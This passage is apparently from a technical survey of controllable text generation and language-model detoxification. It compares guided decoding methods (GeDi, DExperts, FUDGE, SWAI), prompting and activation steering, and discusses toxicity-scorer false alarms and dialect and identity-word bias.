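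The test is independent for PPLM and GeDi but not for DExperts. The comparison was fair to GeDi because Liu and colleagues used the guide and settings its developers had released. GeDi more than halved the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic text, but it also more than doubled perplexity. Diversity hardly changed under GeDi or the full version of DExperts, so neither achieved its low toxicity scores by repeating a few safe phrases.

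Human raters also found DExperts less toxic than unguided GPT-2, but the difference was smaller than the table suggests. When they compared single texts, they chose the DExperts text as less toxic only 10 per cent more often than the GPT-2 text. A small difference would be expected if most texts from either model are harmless.

DExperts also needs little training data. It did about as well as GeDi with an expert and an anti-expert trained on about 41,000 tokens each. For the anti-expert, that meant roughly 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one GPU.

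DExperts works better on some base models than others. In *UniDetox* (2025), a test by another team, it worked on Falcon-7B and Llama 2 7B but did poorly on OPT-6.7B, where even a control based on ordinary GPT-2 samples detoxified better. DExperts and most of the competing methods needed separate tuning for each model.

### High scores for harmless text

Welbl and colleagues checked Perspective's automatic scores against human ratings of 300 texts per method, with at least three raters per text. On average, the human ratings fell along with the scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But raters judged most of the texts that still scored above 0.75 after strong detoxification to be harmless, so the scores overstated how much toxicity was left.

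As toxic texts become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the texts a scorer flags. Suppose 4 per cent of a model's texts are toxic, and the scorer flags all of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. About four in five flagged texts are then toxic. If detoxification removes 95 per cent of the toxic texts and the number of false alarms stays the same, only about one in six flagged texts is toxic.

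A developer who keeps lowering the score from that point is mostly removing harmless text. Welbl and colleagues found, for example, that 30 per cent of the texts scoring above 0.5 from a model trained on heavily filtered data contained the word "gay". They conclude that very low scores leave little room for meaningful improvement, and that further optimisation might only worsen the side effects.

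According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on 31 December 2026, with no direct help for users who need to switch. After that, new results on this scale will be impossible. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call it the de facto standard for automatic toxicity measurement and describe how researchers came to depend on a single proprietary tool. Anyone who wants to compare a new guide with the GPT-2 results will have to rerun the old methods, or find their saved outputs, and score everything with another classifier.

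### Dialect and identity words

The same false alarms do more damage inside a guide because they change what the model writes. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested this on GPT-2 Medium, using four detoxification methods: PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic text, and reranking of ten drafts. They used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African-American English and one in what they call White-Aligned English. They also collected non-toxic tweets containing minority identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim".

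First they measured the perplexity of these human-written tweets under the detoxified models. A rise in perplexity means the model has become less able to produce or predict such text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with identity words.

For GeDi, the gap between dialects grew with the guidance strength. Unguided GPT-2 already had about three times the perplexity on African-American English that it had on the White-Aligned versions. At the highest strength tested, the ratio was almost 400, which means guidance added an average of about 4.9 nats per token to the gap between dialects. The strengths in the perplexity tests were all far below GeDi's usual exponent of 30, at which perplexity was almost infinite.

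Human raters then compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with those of unguided GPT-2. All the methods reduced toxicity, but more than 80 per cent of raters found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's. They preferred GeDi for relevance only half as often on African-American English prompts as on White-Aligned English ones. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English.

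Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all these methods learn from. Annotators who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic. Identity words would cause a problem even if every label were correct. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words for minorities are more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones.

GeDi and DExperts both turn such a correlation into a penalty on the word. Suppose an identity word makes up 0.5 per cent of the words in toxic comments and 0.1 per cent in harmless ones, and the guide relies on these frequencies alone. GeDi then gives the word a 0.17 probability of being non-toxic, compared with 0.5 for a neutral word. This cuts its probability relative to neutral words to a third, even before GeDi applies its large exponent. DExperts divides the harmless frequency by the toxic one and, at its published strength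 of 2, squares the result, which cuts the word's relative probability by a factor of 25. A language model used as a guide can learn that "my friend is gay" is harmless, but only if its training data contain enough similar sentences.

The correlation is still easy to find in recent work. An and colleagues used the texts in RealToxicityPrompts to measure how strongly each token is associated with toxicity. The 50 tokens most typical of toxic text include "black", "woman", "women" and "she", alongside swear words and sexual terms. They also include "man" and "him", so part of the pattern is that toxic text tends to be about people. The tokens most typical of non-toxic text include "government", "company" and "percent". A program that favours these words will move the text towards business news whether or not the original subject was offensive.

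Welbl and colleagues found similar losses in models trained on filtered data. Filtering hurt the models' predictions more for text about women actors than for text about men, and more for African-American English than for White-Aligned English. The experiment used no guide, which supports the view that the harm comes from the toxicity labels rather than from steering.

They also prove that perplexity can hide this kind of loss. Suppose a filter lets through only one in a hundred texts on one topic and every text on other topics. For texts of 100 tokens, cross-entropy on the suppressed topic rises by at most ln(100)/100, or 0.046 nats per token, so perplexity rises by less than 5 per cent although the topic has almost disappeared from the output. A small difference in perplexity between groups is therefore poor evidence of fairness, though a large one is good evidence of bias.

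The automatic scorer also has the dialect problem. By its scores, the unfiltered model produced a toxic text at least once in 25 attempts for 72 per cent of prompts in African-American English and 59 per cent of White-Aligned prompts. Human raters found practically no difference between the dialects (average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10).

To repair a biased guide, Xu and colleagues suggest better instructions for annotators and training methods that tolerate biased data, but acknowledge that the debiasing methods of the time were far from perfect. Zheng and colleagues later proposed penalising cues that help a classifier in only some sources of text. This could remove a bias found in only one forum, but not one that all the sources share, and hostility towards minorities is common to many forums. For now, the practical safeguard is to test a guide separately on harmless text by and about the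 groups its bias is most likely to harm.

### Prompting instruction-tuned models

All the results above are for models that only continue text. Most people now use *instruction-tuned* models, which are further trained to follow written requests, so the obvious alternative to a guide is to ask in the prompt for the kind of text you want.

*Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) compared the two on several models with 7 billion parameters. The guides included FUDGE, DExperts and NeuroLogic, which writes out the most likely continuation of each candidate token and scores the result. *Zero-shot* prompting asks for the attribute, and *few-shot* prompting adds two examples. Each task had 50 prompts, except the news topic, which had 20. Three raters scored each text from 1 to 10 for the attribute. The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned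 Mistral and for texts that Ashok wrote as a human baseline.

| Method | Non-toxic | Positive | World news | Sensational | Exciting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking | 6.56 | 7.67 | 7.16 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 7.18 | 6.97 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 | 6.93 | 7.03 |
| Zero-shot prompt | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.20 | 7.53 |
| Few-shot prompt | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 | 7.04 | 7.55 |
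| Human | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.24 | 7.44 |

A one-line request beat FUDGE by half to three quarters of a point on four of the five tasks and tied with it on sensationalism. It was also about as good as the human writer. The researchers ran DExperts on this model for only the last three tasks, where it scored 7.20, 6.91 and 6.84. They had not refined the prompts, so more careful wording might have increased prompting's lead.

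FUDGE's guide learned from the language model's own outputs, so a mismatch between those outputs and human-written training text can't explain the result. A simpler explanation is that the instruction-tuned model has already learned what makes writing exciting, while a small classifier trained on a limited sample has learned it only roughly. Ashok and Póczos compare prompting with guidance but report no results for the two together, although a guide can steer a model that already has a good prompt.

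Prompting did much worse on requirements that involve counting. It produced a text of exactly ten words 14 per cent of the time. Prompting, reranking and NeuroLogic all failed every time when the text had to contain exactly one noun or exactly two verbs. NeuroLogic was slightly better than prompting at producing exactly three sentences (96 against 88 per cent). A finite automaton of the kind Ctrl-G uses could guarantee a word count, because it only has to count the words.

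Prompts can also become less effective over a long conversation, as they did in the test with students of Japanese. Prompting seems the better first choice for familiar styles, and a guide is worth adding mainly where a prompt has been shown to fail.

### Models that only continue text

Prompts are much weaker on models without instruction tuning. In *UniDetox*, a safety instruction placed before the text had little effect on OPT-6.7B, failed on Falcon-7B and Llama 2 7B, and made the output much less varied.

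The politeness test in which GeDi did badly also used a model without instruction tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. An and colleagues ran the same test on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and had both models rewrite news articles at an elementary, intermediate or advanced reading level. Each task had three classes, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

| Method | Reading level, 8B | Reading level, 1B | Politeness, 8B | Politeness, 1B |
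|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 37% | 29% | 57% | 49% |
| GeDi | 39% | 38% | 22% | 16% |
| DExperts | 35% | 16% | 69% | 71% |
| SWAI | 85% | 71% | 77% | 79% |

SWAI, their own method, replaces the guide model with counts of how often each token occurs in labelled texts of each class. At each step it takes the base model's 100 most likely tokens, picks the half that score as most typical of the wanted class, and adds 1.5 to their logits. This is close to the word bonuses in Hafez, except that SWAI uses data to choose which words get one. Shuffling the scores among the tokens lowered accuracy by 25 to 46 points, so the improvement comes from the word statistics.

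It is surprising that such a simple method could beat two language-model guides, given the case for looking ahead. Reading level may be an unusually favourable attribute, because it depends heavily on vocabulary and every word contributes a little. SWAI also has a strength setting to tune. An and colleagues say that it doesn't require delicate adjustment, but lowering the bonus from 1.5 to 1.0 cut reading-level accuracy from 85 to 65 per cent.

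The table's results for the older guides, GeDi and DExperts, may be unreliable. Each of their accuracies corresponds to a whole number of texts out of 77, which suggests small samples. For reading level, DExperts also has a chance-corrected agreement of exactly zero on both models. This happens when all the texts have the same target level or all get the same label, so its accuracies of 35 and 16 per cent may not be comparable with the other results.

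The toxicity task differed from ordinary detoxification because the model had to produce either toxic or non-toxic text on request. Prompting almost never produced toxic text, so its accuracy was 50 per cent. GeDi reached 53 per cent, DExperts 77 and SWAI 78. DExperts had the highest score on F1, a measure that also counts missed cases, with 0.585, followed by SWAI with 0.552 and GeDi with 0.461. The DExperts and SWAI papers both acknowledge that guidance can also push a model towards harmful text.

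These tests use small open models, so they don't settle how guidance compares with prompting on the largest current ones. Larger instruction-tuned models probably follow stylistic requests better, which would strengthen the case for prompting.

### Activation steering and stronger prompts

*Activation steering* continues PPLM's idea of changing a model's activations, but with less computation. It usually adds a fixed vector, so it needs no gradients during generation. *AxBench* (2025), a large benchmark of such methods, found them "far behind" simple prompting and fine-tuning, although one new method, ReFT-r1, closed part of the gap.

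*Steering LLMs?* (2026) responds to that result by arguing that *sparse autoencoders*, networks that split a model's activations into separate features, can outperform simple baselines. The researchers tried steering each feature at 20 strengths and chose the best one. Prompting has no strength setting, so they reported its average score. Choosing a strength is legitimate, since a user would do the same, but it gives steering 20 attempts and prompting only one. A fair comparison might also allow 20 prompts.

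*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) points out that a prompt often can't override a model's habits, especially for behaviour far from its training, and that fine-tuning is impractical for a service that has to switch between personas. It strengthens the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) by contrasting next-token distributions, as DExperts does with its experts. ROSE, a similar method for safety by Wang and colleagues, contrasts a prompt with a carefully written reverse prompt.

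Methods of this kind use the prompted model as the guide, so developers don't have to train a second model or match vocabularies. These methods still require an extra run of the large model at each step, which a small guide avoids.

### What each method needs from the base model

How much access the user has to the base model often decides the choice before accuracy comes into it.

| Method | What the user must be able to get or change | Restriction on the guide |
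|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Activations and gradients | New classifier for each base model |
| GeDi, DExperts | Next-token probabilities, ideally for the whole vocabulary | Same tokens as the base model |
| FUDGE | Next-token probabilities for the candidates it scores | Same tokens as the base model |
| Reranking | Finished texts | None |
| Prompting | The prompt | No guide |

PPLM is practical only for someone who runs the base model on their own hardware. The other guides need only a remote interface that returns enough probabilities. In 2021 OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 returned the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Liu and colleagues found this was enough to detoxify Ada, a version of GPT-3. The share of prompts that produced at least one toxic text fell from 52 to 11 per cent, about the same as on GPT-2.

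A shorter list would give the guide fewer tokens to choose from, and the guide can't promote a token that the interface doesn't return. If an interface returns only finished text, the user can only prompt and rerank. Remote guidance is slow even when the list is long enough, because the user's program has to pick each token and send the longer prefix back before it can get the next list.

The need for shared tokens is easier to overcome, by converting predictions to bytes, but this still requires the base model's probabilities.

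### Text written out of order

All three founding methods rely on the base model writing from left to right. *Diffusion language models* instead start with a block of masked positions and predict tokens for all of them at once. They keep the predictions with the highest confidence, leave the other positions masked, and repeat until the block is full, so the last word of a sentence may be fixed before the first.

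This leaves GeDi and FUDGE without the input they were trained on, a complete prefix followed by one candidate token. *DLM-SWAI* (An and Han, 2026) avoids the problem by applying SWAI's word scores to every masked position at every step. The scores also influence the order of writing, because a favoured token receives a higher confidence score and the program is more likely to fix it in place early.

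They tested the method on two instruction-tuned diffusion models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion), using the same reading-level and politeness data as before.

| Method | Reading level, LLaDA | Politeness, LLaDA | Reading level, Dream | Politeness, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 35% | 63% | 30% | 53% |
| Activation steering | 41% | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| Word scores | 57% | 64% | 66% | 61% |

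Word scores clearly helped with reading level, but for politeness on LLaDA they did no better than a prompt. The judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with the original politeness labels only 72 per cent of the time, so it could not have detected a small difference in politeness.

Bayes' theorem itself does not depend on the order of writing. For a partly filled text s, a position i and a candidate token v, the exact correction is still

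p(v at i | s, a) = p(v at i | s) × p(a | s, v at i) / p(a | s)

A guide in the style of FUDGE could in principle learn the success probability from texts with random gaps instead of texts cut off at the end. This would be harder to learn, because a text of 20 tokens has only 20 non-empty prefixes but about a million partly masked versions. Filling several positions in one step causes a further error, because two tokens may each make the attribute likely alone but spoil it together. A guide that scores the tokens separately can't detect this until the program has filled in both.
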